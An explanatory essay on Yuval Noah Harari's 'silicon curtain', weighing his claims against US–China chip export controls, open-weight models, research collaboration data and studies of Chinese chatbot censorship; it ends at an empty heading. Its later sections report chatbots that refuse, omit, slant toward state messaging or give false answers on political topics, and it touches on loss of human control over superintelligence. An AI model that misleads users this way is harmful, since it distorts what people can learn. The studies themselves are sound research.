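# Yuval Noah Harari's "silicon curtain": rival AI powers, opaque algorithms and the evidence for each

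## What Harari means by the silicon curtain

The silicon curtain is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's image for a world divided by artificial intelligence (AI). He uses it in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information from the Stone Age to AI, and models the phrase on the Iron Curtain, the border between the Soviet bloc and the West during the Cold War. He gives it two senses. In the geopolitical sense, the curtain separates rival powers, each with its own chips, software and AI. In the human–AI sense, it separates all of humanity from AI systems that people can no longer understand.

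Harari has a doctorate from Oxford, has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and has sold more than 50 million books, including *Sapiens*, his best known. He comes to AI as a historian, and both curtains follow from a claim about how information affected human societies long before computers.

### Information that binds, machines that decide

People can maintain close bonds with a few hundred others at most, yet the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members. Harari argues that Catholics don't need to know one another, because they all know the same stories, and a single story can connect an unlimited number of people. He calls the result an information network, which can include documents and machines as well as people. The information its members exchange holds the network together.

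The information need not be true. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema, Harari points out that artists have made billions of portraits of Jesus, though nobody knows what he looked like. But a government that wants an atom bomb needs correct physics. It also needs millions of miners, builders and farmers to work together, and it gets them to do so through an ideology, which may well be false. Harari thinks this is why societies have usually put order ahead of truth.

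So a network can be very strong even when it is badly wrong, and its ability to correct its own mistakes then matters a lot. Harari uses this ability to distinguish dictatorships from democracies. In a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, which makes the decisions. In a democracy, many separate bodies make decisions, and elections, courts and a free press can correct the people at the top.

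AI joins these networks as a new kind of member. "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent", Harari writes, meaning that it can process information and reach decisions without a person. People have to choose what a printing press prints and which city a bomb hits. He points to computers that already make decisions about mortgages, jobs and prison.

When Harari calls AI an "agent", he has in mind an "AI bureaucrat" rather than a robot with ambitions. AI systems would gain power from their places inside banks, armies and hospitals. As a comparison, he asked Gardels to think of a brilliant corporate tax lawyer. The lawyer alone on the savannah is weaker than any lion, but the same lawyer inside the American legal system has more power than all the lions in the world, because the lawyer knows how to use that system.

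### Two curtains on two pages

Both senses appear in the prologue, one right after the other. Harari first dismisses the Hollywood picture of robots shooting people in the streets as unlikely and a distraction, then describes two scenarios that worry him more.

In one of Harari's two scenarios, AI worsens existing human conflicts. A curtain "made of silicon chips and computer codes rather than barbed wire" separates rival powers, an arms race gives them ever more destructive weapons, and a small incident could start a catastrophe. In the other, the curtain separates "all humans from our new AI overlords". Algorithms that nobody can understand or stop manage people's lives, reshape politics and culture, and perhaps re-engineer bodies and minds. Harari says that Beijing, Moscow and Washington are the wrong places to look for this second danger, because Chinese, Russians and Americans would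 all be on the same side of the curtain.

The comparison with the Iron Curtain suits the geopolitical sense much better than the human–AI one. The Iron Curtain kept each side from seeing the other, while a curtain between humans and AI would mostly hide the algorithms from us. Harari counts algorithms that know more about us than we know about ourselves among the everyday realities of 2024.

His other favourite image, the cocoon, also shifts between the two senses. In the prologue of *Nexus*, a web of algorithms cocoons people no matter where they live, but later in the book rival populations have separate cocoons. Readers who see the word quoted therefore have to check which sense he means.

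### How the world splits

Harari discusses the geopolitical sense in its own chapter, "The Silicon Curtain: Global Empire or Global Split?", and fears both outcomes named in the title.

Harari's argument begins with the concentration of information. He told Gardels that the Soviet Union tried to bring its economic information to one centre, where people couldn't process it fast enough to decide well. AI might reverse that disadvantage, because a model improves with the extra data that would overwhelm an official. Harari presents this as a hypothesis and warns that a centralised AI will still make mistakes, and that a system with only one centre has nobody to correct them. Political leaders have still taken the idea seriously. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in the same year China's government set a goal of leading by 2030.

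A power that won this race would be a digital empire, ruling others through data, software and AI more than through territory. The countries it ruled would be data colonies. The old empires took raw materials such as cotton or rubber from their colonies, made them into goods at home and sold those back. Data colonialism repeats the pattern with records of people's purchases, posts and illnesses. For example, an AI doctor is trained abroad on a poor country's medical records, and that country then pays to consult it.

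Harari thinks data colonialism could turn out worse than the original kind. Data crosses the world instantly, whereas cotton had to be shipped, so the imperial centre can gather all of it. Work may disappear from the colonies too. Textiles make up 84 per cent of Bangladesh's exports, and a garment worker who loses a job to a machine can't easily move into AI. Harari also cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that China and North America will take 70 per cent of AI's economic benefits by 2030.

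The analogy is imperfect because data, unlike cotton, can be exported and kept. A data colony that sends copies of its medical records abroad could still use the originals to train its own AI doctor. It would probably lack the money and computing power to do so, however, so Harari's worry still holds in that respect.

Governments can defend themselves against digital empire by shutting out foreign technology. China blocks Google, Facebook and YouTube, Russia bans most Western social media, and India and Iran restrict various foreign platforms. These bans are also the beginning of the silicon curtain. The chapter's two outcomes are therefore less separate than its title suggests, because the threat of a global empire helps push the world toward a global split.

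If no single empire wins, the rivals build incompatible systems. In The Irish Times review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Pat Carty compares this to old railway companies laying tracks of incompatible gauges. Washington's limits on chip sales to China and its pressure on allies to avoid equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei both encourage this separation. The separate systems then follow different rules. China has embraced social credit, the scoring of people's behaviour, while the United States has rejected it.

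Harari's argument then turns from engineering to culture and becomes much more speculative. He expects the division to end by "enclosing different people in separate information cocoons", and he imagines the people inside disagreeing about very basic things. Early Christians expected to rise again in the body, while later ones put their hopes in the soul. Digital spheres might split in a similar way, with one treating online life as the real one and AI systems as agents in their own right, and another holding to the physical world and regarding AI as equipment. He offers this as an example of how far apart the spheres could drift, and thinks the actual divide may be stranger.

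Such a world would also be more prone to war. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that a first strike meant its own destruction. Cyber weapons make that less certain. The Irish Times' review points out that one side may convince itself that its malware has disabled the other's means of retaliation, and strike.

### Why the first curtain makes the second likelier

Every step in that chain could happen even if humans understood the AI involved. The two senses of "silicon curtain" are connected at the last step, where cooperation fails. Harari told Gardels that a world split into rival systems would make it "very, very difficult" to act together on the largest threats, and he named climate change and the rise of AI.

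The reasoning would go roughly as follows. If one power holds back a system that its own experts can't explain, it immediately loses ground to its rivals, and it gets the full benefit of its caution only if they hold back too. The curtain makes it hard to see whether they do. So both sides deploy systems that they would rather have studied for longer, and people on both sides end up living under algorithms they don't understand.

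Harari argues that the human–AI curtain could also come down in a single, undivided empire, because dictators are vulnerable to their own subordinates. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates overthrew dozens or made them puppets. A dictator who relies on AI gains a subordinate more capable than any general, which is dangerous because whoever controls the dictator controls the empire.

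Distrust is central to the afterword of the 2025 paperback. According to a reader's summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, the afterword warns that the race speeds up because humans distrust one another, yet they assume they will be able to trust the superintelligence they are hurrying to build. Harari had made the same case to students in Tokyo that March. According to the organisers' account, Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he asks people from leading American and Chinese developers why they are rushing, and they answer that they can't trust their competitors, who would win if they slowed down. When he asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, they say yes.

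These two answers clash less than Harari suggests. A developer can train and test its own model but not a competitor, so it has some reason to trust the model more. His evidence also comes from private conversations. But the difference in experience is hard to dismiss. Humans have practiced trusting one another for thousands of years, and that trust now supports a trade network of eight billion people, while they have no experience with superintelligent machines.

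The Cold War provides a better objection to the link. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed on limits to missiles in 1972, while the Iron Curtain was still in place, so division made agreement hard but not impossible. Harari's partial answer is that AI is the more confusing threat. He said at a Keio University X Dignity Center event that nobody gains from a nuclear war, whereas AI offers so much that people find its dangers difficult to see. That seems right, and it's a reason to expect weaker agreements rather than none.

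### Grounds for hope

Harari presents both curtains as possibilities rather than forecasts. "Nothing is deterministic", he told Gardels, and he writes in the prologue only that the curtain "might come to" divide people. His model for cooperation is the football World Cup, where nations that badly want to beat each other still agree on the rules. He can also point to a small precedent in AI. In 2023, he notes, close to thirty governments, including those of China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that AI could cause catastrophic harm, though acknowledging a danger is much easier than giving something up to avoid it.

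Harari's larger historical argument is that humans have learned restraint in war and so might learn more. By his figures, kings and emperors used to spend more than half their budgets on their armies, while in the early twenty-first century the average government spent 6 to 7 per cent on its military and about 10 per cent on health care. This ground for hope has weakened since he wrote the book. At an event held by Keio University's X Dignity Center, he said that the trend had reversed since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that he felt the chance of a global agreement on AI had disappeared after the last American election.

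Harari's remedy for the human–AI curtain is institutional: Australian Book Review's critic quotes his call for bodies that "combine the powers of humans and computers" to keep new algorithms safe and fair. Dennis Duncan, in *Yuval Noah Harari's 'Nexus' explores AI risks and offers policy solutions*, cites the more everyday example of email spam. Spam used to waste millions of hours, but by 2015 Google's filter was blocking 99.9 per cent of it. Harari concludes that the big technology companies can usually design better algorithms when they want to. But spam is an easy case, because everybody except the spammers wanted it gone and users can easily see whether the filter has worked.

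By October 2026 Harari sounded more urgent. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an extract from a London stage conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa, he says that humans are still in control and can stay there if they make the right decisions. He also says that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. These statements are consistent only because he recommends using existing AI in medicine and transport and not racing to superintelligence. His hope depends on humans choosing not to build superintelligence, and he doesn't expect them to control it if they do. A split world makes that joint restraint difficult.

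### How reviewers read the phrase

The prologue gives the silicon curtain two meanings, and reviewers have picked one or the other. Carty, in The Irish Times, takes it as a split between China and the United States. Duncan, whose New York Times review was headlined *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, describes it as descending "between us and the algorithms we have created".

The Jerusalem Post's reviewer reads the curtain in a third way, as a divide between nations that have advanced AI and nations that don't. This fairly describes data colonialism, which depends on who owns the models and who only supplies the data, but it matches neither sense in the prologue. The choice of reading affects how to test the idea. Incompatible technology and diverging information would be evidence of a curtain between Washington and Beijing, whereas a curtain between rich and poor nations would put both capitals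 on the same side.

*Nexus* became a bestseller, and critics disagreed about how much of it was new or well argued. Manik Konch (2025), in *Review of "Nexus"*, calls the analysis sweeping and finds Harari cautiously optimistic, trusting in wise regulation and collective responsibility. Australian Book Review's critic found the material on social media "not new" but still startling. Duncan thought the theory of information in the historical half was too vague and too open to counterexample to be of much use, but he called the half on AI a useful and well-informed primer.

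## Chips and models: how far the United States and China have separated

If Harari's curtain between rival powers is forming, we would expect the United States and China to rely on different chips, models and research, and other countries to feel pressure to choose one set. As of late 2026, this describes chips fairly well but models poorly, because people in each country use the other's models.

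### Chips behind a licence

The American part of the curtain is a system of export controls. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan. Earlier restrictions had named particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2022 rules a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind frontier AI in general.

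After the United States first limited the performance of chips sold to China, the American chip designer Nvidia made the H800 for that market, with performance just below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 to build its V3 and R1 models. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for its H20 inventory as a result.

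Washington relented within months. In July 2025 it agreed to license the H20, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Chinese regulators had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the H20. This differs from the Iron Curtain because the US was loosening its restrictions in return for a share of sales, while China was partly restricting purchases.

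The latest American rule tightens export controls again. A Chinese lab that can't import a chip can rent one in a Malaysian data centre and use it over the internet. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) describes the rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule also treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and cloud companies have until February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

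By the research firm SemiAnalysis's count, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the export controls. That is roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The controls haven't cut off China's supply, but they have raised costs for Chinese developers and, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), helped keep the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead.

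China responded partly by building its own chips and partly by imposing its own export controls. In *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the trade scholar Cui describes one exchange of restrictions. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic components require, and on some semiconductor and AI items. The law firm White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains that these included a 50 per cent ownership rule much like the American one. After Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met that October, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year.

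Asia Society's researchers came away from the World AI Conference in Shanghai with the impression that Chinese companies still resent the American chip controls more than the tariffs, according to their report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Several people at the conference also argued that a lab short of chips has less computing power to spare for testing its models' safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, the controls also contribute slightly to the human–AI curtain.

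### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are harder to stop at a border than chips because they are files. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download one and use it however they like. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back.

Chinese companies have released many such files. Over the year to July 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the New York-based platform where developers share open models, the largest share of any country. The figure comes from *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published on Guangming Online. Xinhua tends to favour good news about China, though the data come from an American company. A bigger problem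 is that download counts don't measure how widely a model is used, because automated systems can fetch the same model many times and a student's download counts the same as a bank's.

Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of which models people actually use. In research papers, American and Chinese scientists used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in both countries used models from both, with a mild preference for their own country's. Chinese developers also adopted American open models on a large scale. American patents, however, often mention ChatGPT, Claude or Llama but almost never DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers avoid mentioning Chinese models that companies do use. It's also possible that American firms test Chinese models in the lab but leave them out of their products. Patents can't show which explanation is right.

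The chip controls may even have encouraged this openness. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub "forked" language-model projects, meaning they made a personal copy to build on. Around major American policy events, forks rose by 0.143 a week per China-linked project, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 a week per US-linked project. A worldwide burst of enthusiasm is an unlikely explanation, because forks of US-linked projects rose much less, but a big Chinese model launch that happened to fall near a new rule could produce the same pattern. Still, it is reasonable to expect the effect, because a company without enough chips to serve the whole world from its own data centres can publish its model and let users run it on their own chips.

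Open weights don't fit Harari's picture of a digital empire well either. An American hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no patient records to China. The hospital does get any political slant the Chinese developer trained into the model, and the developer gains influence and perhaps prestige, but not the foreign data that data colonialism requires.

### Beijing's hand on the next release

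On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and large computing clusters. The proposal showed that China might not always let its models be exported so freely. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the controls are part of a wider revision that would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, some of them in medicine and solar power.

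*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft lets people abroad keep using Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface, but applies controls to companies that want to license the underlying technology to foreigners or install it on servers overseas. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, explains that a model counts as restricted if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, so it would be restricted if DeepSeek had not already published its weights. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, exceeds the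 parameter threshold and is closed, so it gets no exemption. Models trained on what the state classifies as "core data" could not leave China at all.

The exemption covers only models that have already been released. Exporters of listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement, although the rules are not yet final. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that within a week, a social media account with ties to state television said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, but a company that needs permission to publish can still be refused. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba and others in July about limiting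 foreign access to their most advanced models.

Beijing has shown that it will block a foreign sale of a Chinese AI company. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least two billion dollars. By Rong's account, Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks of the news and prohibited the sale in April 2026; Manus abandoned it in August.

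Webster doubts that the Chinese government has settled on either openness or control. In a July speech, Xi called for open source and sharing but also for security and "controllability". Chinese companies have made a commercial argument for openness, warning regulators that stricter controls could lose them customers abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. China seems most likely to keep releasing models openly but hold back a few of the strongest or most sensitive ones, which would create a partial curtain, this time imposed by China.

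### Research: the biggest partnership and still too small

Two studies of scientific collaboration appear to contradict each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) concludes that the two countries have been drifting apart since the 2000s and now form two poles.

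Gallo and colleagues started with nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year they built one network linking countries that wrote papers together and another linking countries by citations. Raw counts can be misleading because some countries collaborate much more than others overall. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, yet it accounted for about 5 per cent of Italy's collaborations and nearly 15 per cent of Tunisia's. So they generated random networks in which each country kept, on average, its total collaborations and its number of partners, and compared the real links with those. They called a link significant if, averaged over 2017 to 2021, it was more than two standard deviations stronger than expected by chance.

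By that test, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two had no significant tie with each other. Their joint papers and mutual citations increased, but by less than expected from the growth of their research, and the shortfall widened.

Both findings can be true because one counts joint papers and the other compares that count with the number expected by chance. In an invented example, two large countries write 300 papers together when 400 would be expected, and two small countries write 100 when 50 would be expected. The large countries write more joint papers than any other pair, but fewer than expected.

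This is less clearly evidence of a silicon curtain. Gallo and colleagues found that the most productive European countries were also drifting apart from one another, though no one suggests that such a curtain divides France and Germany. Countries with large research systems may simply need to collaborate less with each other. The AI papers also stop in 2021, a year before the chip controls, so they can't show how those controls affected collaboration. The safest reading is that ties between American and Chinese science had loosened well before the current race, from a very high level of contact.

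### Countries that deal with both

If the world split into two closed blocs, other states would have to join one. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies three states that have tried not to join either.

South Korea has the least freedom to choose between the United States and China. It depends on the United States for its security, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and its chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix run factories there. When American export controls threatened those factories, Seoul negotiated waivers that let them keep receiving American equipment. Tran describes this as delay and hedging, in which South Korea puts off choosing because a wrong choice would be hard to undo. Washington can revoke the waivers, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might.

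Singapore cooperates with each power on particular tasks. It hosts data centres for Amazon, Google and Microsoft and has written AI rules that companies from either bloc can follow. India's influence is more diplomatic. It works with the United States on technology and also speaks for developing countries. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, it pushed the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

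These cases show that states can avoid a general choice between the United States and China, at least for a while, though they may still have to make particular ones. Ten months after Tran presented Singapore as a model of flexible alignment, the American rule on remote access put Singapore on the list of diversion risks. Singapore can still write AI standards that both sides accept, but if it wants the best American chips, it now has to satisfy Washington about who uses them.

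The research data complicate the division further. Gallo and colleagues placed Britain and Germany with the United States, while France, Japan and Canada grew closer to both powers. South Korea, Singapore, India and Taiwan all moved towards China and away from the United States, although two of them rely on American military support. In the Cold War, a country's alliance was a good guide to where its technology came from. Now a country that depends on American weapons can also sell chips to China and write more of its papers with Chinese colleagues.

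### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing also hold limited talks about AI. They held their first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a further dialogue and a channel for telling each other about incidents involving advanced AI.

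Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

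Without a text, neither side can hold the other to much. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that someone switched the system on that morning. The incident channel is more useful, since it would let one government warn the other before a malfunction was mistaken for an attack. The timing also suggests that the thaw is limited. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that BIS issued its rule on remote access in the week of the visit, and that American officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation. Even so, the two governments reached a thin bilateral agreement, although Harari had given up hope of a global one.

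### Whether AI is really the cause

A sceptic could accept all of this and say that Harari has blamed the wrong thing. China blocked Google and Facebook long before chatbots were widely used, and its research was already diverging from America's in the 2000s, when AI had little strategic importance. On this view, the two powers were going to fall out over whichever technology mattered most, which happened to be AI. The November rule fits this view, since Washington seems far more worried about China having AI than about other foreign countries having it. BIS restricted chips for Singapore and Thailand, which are on good terms with Washington, because the computing power might end up serving China.

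Harari can concede most of that. In his scenario in *Nexus*, AI makes existing conflicts worse, and he argues that it raises the stakes and concentrates power. A country with a weak textile industry can import its shirts, but he fears that falling behind in AI might make it another country's data colony.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the argument more precisely in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Even a reluctant state has reason to race, they argue, if the first to build superintelligence might dominate the rest. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile arsenals, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win.

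The argument's weak point is its assumption that the winner takes everything. Rendall and colleagues themselves mention analysts who expect countermeasures or espionage to erode any lead, and they write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The spread of open-weight models also counts against Harari, since it gives strong AI to people who could never have built it. But believing there is a prize is enough to make countries race. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.

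The United States and China are separating because of geopolitics, but chips are central to the split because of AI. Graphics processors were made for video games before they became the standard hardware for training large models, and it's hard to imagine Washington policing who rents them in Malaysia if they were still used only for games.

The United States and China are closest to a full separation in chips, despite leaks and occasional paid exceptions. People in both countries still use each other's models and scientific papers, though their scientists collaborate less than expected given their numbers. Most other countries haven't joined a bloc. The situation is most likely to change for the newest models, because China's government now has a say before a company publishes one.

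## Chatbots: whether users in each country get a different picture of the world

Harari predicts separate information cocoons by comparing AI systems to incompatible railway gauges and extrapolating from today's internet. China already blocks many American sites, and few Americans use Chinese search engines. If each side's AI systems are trained on its own data and subject to its own laws, the gap should widen.

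Harari's thought experiment about online and physical identity suggests how far the two spheres could diverge. A sphere that puts the online self first might see deleting someone's account as close to murder, while one that puts the body first might see it as a customer service problem. The two sides would struggle to agree on what counts as harm, let alone on a treaty against it. Nobody can test that yet, but we can test whether chatbots from the two countries give different answers.

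The railway comparison fits chatbots less well than chips. A person in Ohio can ask DeepSeek a question in English and read the answer. If cocoons form around chatbots, the likely causes are how developers train them and what governments block, rather than incompatible technology.

### The same questions, put to both sides

Asking a chatbot directly about its politics gives unreliable results, because small changes in wording can change the answer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated on a five-point scale how favourable its description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human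 rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because each model rated its own descriptions, a model that mistakes praise for neutral description would distort its score.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested subjects where we would most expect a difference. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the topics from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The models refused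 less often in English, but language made much less difference than the model's country of origin.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics explains a good part of the gap on sensitive ones, and not just that Chinese models are weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that answered most freely, also came out before China's content rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. That timing may explain its openness, but so could its academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

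The US government reached a similar result with a different measure. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. The rates were still fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading Communist Party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. When CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the figures were about 7 per cent in English and 26 per cent in Chinese, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. CAISI is part of a government that wants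 American AI to win, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. However, Pan and Xu also found more censorship in Chinese than in English.

A chatbot may refuse political requests because of censorship or because it avoids all sensitive topics. To separate the two, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of the same requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. China's censors similarly often leave criticism up on social media but remove posts that could bring people onto the streets. Across all ten models, though, the overall difference in political refusals between Chinese and other developers depended on which models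 the study included.

### Refusal, omission and slant

When a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, the user knows it and can look elsewhere if other sources are available. An omission is harder to notice. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, for example, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

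Some answers were false. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This could be censorship, or the model may have made up the answer because its training data contained almost nothing about him, which could itself be a result of censorship. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan refused the most questions but was no less accurate than OpenAI's models by this measure.

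Chatbots can also slant answers to questions where a user has no reason to expect it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment with questions about other countries' politics, human rights and minorities. On the sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Sometimes the answer dropped the country in question altogether, which most readers would surely notice, though they could much more easily miss a favourable adjective.

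### "Is China an autocracy?"

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training data can change a model's answer to a single question. The researchers took Llama 2, an older open-weight model from the American company Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on different collections of Chinese documents. They then asked each copy, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy.

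The original model answered that China is an autocracy, with power concentrated in the central government. A copy trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web documents gave the same answer. A version trained on 64,000 articles from state-controlled news that the government hadn't directly scripted answered that China is not an autocracy and has a "hybrid" system. A version trained on the same number of government-scripted articles described China as a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". All four were versions of one American model, so the difference in their answers came from their training text.

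The language of the question also matters. Across 144 prompts about China, the scripted articles shifted the retrained model's answers most in Chinese, with large effects in Japanese too, since the two languages share many characters. Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial American models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When an AI model was the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

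These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. If two neighbours in Vancouver ask the same chatbot about Xi Jinping, one in Chinese and one in English, they may well get different impressions of him. This divides users by language, not by state and technology as Harari's curtain does. The division comes partly from Chinese state media entering the training data of American models. Waight and colleagues matched over three million documents in an open training dataset to state-coordinated articles, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

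### In the model or in the service

Some censorship happens after the model has begun to answer. *Echoes of Power* (2025), a comparison of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, reports cases in which DeepSeek began a reply, stopped abruptly and replaced it with a suggestion to change the subject. The model could evidently produce an answer, but the hosted service withheld it. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot can even erase the whole conversation from the user's history. People who download a model and run it on their own computers avoid these filters.

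Developers can train censorship into the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek's R1 showed censorship in several languages and passed it on to models distilled from it, meaning models trained on its outputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, or recurring pattern in a model's internal calculations, in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and links it to alignment with the Chinese government.

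Anyone with the weights can try to train such habits out, and it may not take much material. In the Llama experiment, training on 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time, and training in the other direction could presumably work too. But many developers will have no reason to try. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices, for example, is unlikely to check what the model writes about Tiananmen Square.

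Retraining also helps people in China much less. The government requires public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Even if a Chinese company built its chatbot on an American open-weight model, the chatbot would still have to follow Chinese content rules.

### American models disagree too

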